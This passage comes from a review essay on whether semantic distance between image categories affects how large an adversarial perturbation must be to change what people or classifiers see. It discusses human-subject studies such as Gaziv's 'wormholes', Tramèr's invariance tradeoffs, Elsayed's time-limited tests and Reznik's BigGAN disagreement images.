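| Photographs of the same categories from elsewhere | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

Noise contains no source class to compete with the target, which may explain its high rate. An arbitrary photograph may also show none of the nine animals. If so, participants had no correct answer, and even a faint resemblance to the target could decide their response. The similar rates for different starting images therefore don't show that semantic distance is unimportant.

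In another test, the researchers used new target classes, including koala, zebra and lobster. They averaged a classifier's activations over 60 images of each class and searched for pixel changes that moved the starting image's activations towards that average. People still tended to choose the target class, but less often on average than in the earlier tests.

From these results, Gaziv and colleagues conclude that arbitrary images have "wormholes" nearby, small changes that make a person see a semantically very different category. If so, a small perturbation can be enough even for people and even when the classes are semantically distant. Semantic distance could still affect how large the perturbation must be, but a success rate at a single size limit doesn't show whether it does.

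They leave open whether every image has a wormhole to at least one other category, whether wormholes lead to every category, and whether they are the same for everyone. They take the 60% success rate as a sign that a typical image is close to several categories, but not always to all of them. Adversarially trained classifiers are imperfect models of human vision, so a search that relies on them may miss changes that would work. A failed switch from dog to crab could mean that no small change would work or that the search missed one.

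### Equal lengths and unequal changes in meaning

The length of a pixel change is also a poor measure of how much a picture's meaning has changed. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in one photograph with a pineapple, using a change of length 19, and a hermit crab in another with a strawberry, using a change of length 22. Random changes of the same lengths did not alter what either photograph showed.

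Replacing a small object in a photograph can take a much smaller change than replacing a large one. If two photographs are 130 apart and the difference is spread evenly over the picture, replacing a region that covers 2% of the picture takes a change of length 130 × √0.02, or about 18. Replacing half of the picture takes about 92. Turning a dog into a lobster could therefore take five times as large a change in a close-up as in a photograph where the dog is far away, although the difference in meaning is the same. Testing semantically close and distant target classes on the same photographs reduces the effect of object size on the comparison.

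Tramèr and colleagues say a better distance measure would have to place every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. They prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled example. Therefore, no simple correction to pixel length can make it match meaning.

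They also changed handwritten digits so that people would read them as different digits. For each original, their algorithm found a training image of another digit that looked similar after small shifts and rotations, then copied over some of the parts that differed. They showed the results to 40 people. For 55 of 100 digits, at least 70% of those who judged the image chose the same new label. The successful changes altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

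Classifiers often kept the old label on altered digits that people read differently. An ordinary network agreed with people on 80% of these digits, while a network adversarially trained against changes of limited Euclidean length agreed on only 27%. The changes were outside the limits used in its training, but the result shows that such a classifier can still predict the source class when people see a different digit.

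Adversarial training could hide an effect of semantic distance by making close pairs of classes seem almost as hard to switch as distant ones. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. If adversarial training makes a classifier ignore such changes, it raises the perturbation needed for pairs that people can easily turn into each other.

### Related and unrelated categories in human tests

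Other studies have tested people on images perturbed towards related and unrelated classes, but none compares the two under equal conditions. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used ten classifiers to design perturbations and showed the images to 38 people for about 0.07 seconds each. Some perturbations moved an image towards a related class (between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage). People made more mistakes on these images than on images with the same perturbation added upside down.

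Other images came from an unrelated class, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog". For that image, participants could answer only "cat" or "dog". Participants chose the target class more often than chance, and this effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. It can't be compared with the effect for related classes, because participants looking at an airplane had no correct option, unlike those looking at a perturbed cat. The limit on pixel changes was also higher for the unrelated images, at 40/255 instead of 32/255.

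Elsayed and colleagues concluded that they had not really changed the class of the image, because people with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object. The mistakes therefore show a bias in people's quick judgements.

A similar bias appears with smaller changes and no time limit. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of the same picture. For example, they perturbed one towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", then asked which looked more like a cat. When each pixel changed by at most 2/255, people picked the intended image 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A neural network did so 85.3% of the time. People who classified single images still mostly named the original class, even with changes of up to 16/255.

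The other pairs of targets were sheep and chair, dog and bottle, and elephant and clock. The strength of the bias varied between pairs. However, the starting picture showed a third class, such as an omelette, so the experiment compared two targets with each other and didn't vary how far each was from the source class.

The answer options people are given can affect their choices as much as the perturbation does. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports that people's agreement with networks was weak and partly due to educated guesses based on features such as colour. If "lobster" were the only reddish option on a list, people might choose it for any picture with a red tint. A test of semantic distance would need a close and a distant target class that are equally easy to guess from such features.

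#### When the distant switch is easier

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, found that a switch between two distant categories was easier than one between two related categories. They tried to turn human faces into monkey faces, monkey faces into human faces, and noise patterns into human faces, which they call a shift between "two distant categories". They tested people and also recorded from face-selective neurons in two monkeys. Turning human faces into monkey faces was the hardest of the three.

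Even between the same two categories, success depended on the direction of the switch. At the largest change tested, about 11% of the brightness range for a typical pixel, the best method made the neurons respond as if to the target category for 69% of the monkey faces but only 21% of the human faces. A symmetric distance measure can't explain this difference, just as it can't explain the one between ships and planes in the scratch experiment. The ease of switching noise images is weak evidence against an effect of semantic distance, because noise is an unusual source class with no object for people to continue recognising.

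#### Images between two categories

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed results for pairs of classes, in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They used a diffusion model to generate digits that were ambiguous to classifiers, for example by guiding an image so that one classifier predicted "3" and another predicted "7". They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. An image counted as a success if at least 80% of the answers named one of the two intended digits and each digit received at least 10%.

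More than 35% of the images counted as successes for the pairs 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but fewer than 3% did for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. The digits 1 and 7 have similar shapes, as do 4 and 9, which fits the idea that people can easily cross the boundary between similar classes. The measure is rough because each image received only about six answers, so one person who disagreed with the others could make a clear digit count as a success.

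Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with natural images and the nine animal categories that Gaziv and colleagues had used. The pairs with the highest success rates were bird and monkey, crab and insect, and frog and turtle. Crabs and insects are both arthropods, and frogs and turtles are easy to think of as related. But birds and monkeys aren't especially close in meaning, and the top three don't include cats and dogs, probably the closest pair. The results give some support to the idea that similarity matters, but they measure how often an ambiguous image can be made, not how much a photograph must change.

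### Do classifiers and people share the same boundaries?

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) provides strong evidence that an adversarially trained classifier could not replace people in a test of semantic distance, although Gaziv and colleagues' results might suggest that it could. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues searched BigGAN's inputs for images on which two adversarially trained classifiers disagreed, for example with one predicting "lion" and the other "container ship". Sixty people then chose between the two predicted classes for 1,008 such images in total.

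Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices only 49% to 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time, so the images weren't simply too ambiguous. Even when all ten people who judged an image agreed, the classifiers did no better than chance.

The search had targeted weaknesses in these four classifiers, so Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 others that were not used to make the images. These 17 agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Classifiers that resisted pixel perturbations better did not agree with people more often.

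The two studies are compatible because Gaziv and colleagues tested changes close to real photographs, whereas adversarial training does not directly train a classifier on images further away, such as many of those from BigGAN. A classifier can therefore guide a search towards something people recognise as a crab, yet place the boundary between dog and crab where people would not. The perturbation length at which its prediction switches does not reliably estimate the length at which people's answers would switch.

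Reznik and colleagues used four animal classes and four vehicle classes, so their data include both related pairs, such as golden retriever and lion, and unrelated pairs, such as golden retriever and garbage truck. However, they report agreement for each classifier, not for each pair of classes. A breakdown by pair would show where people and classifiers disagree, but not how large a change either needs, because the search had no starting photograph.
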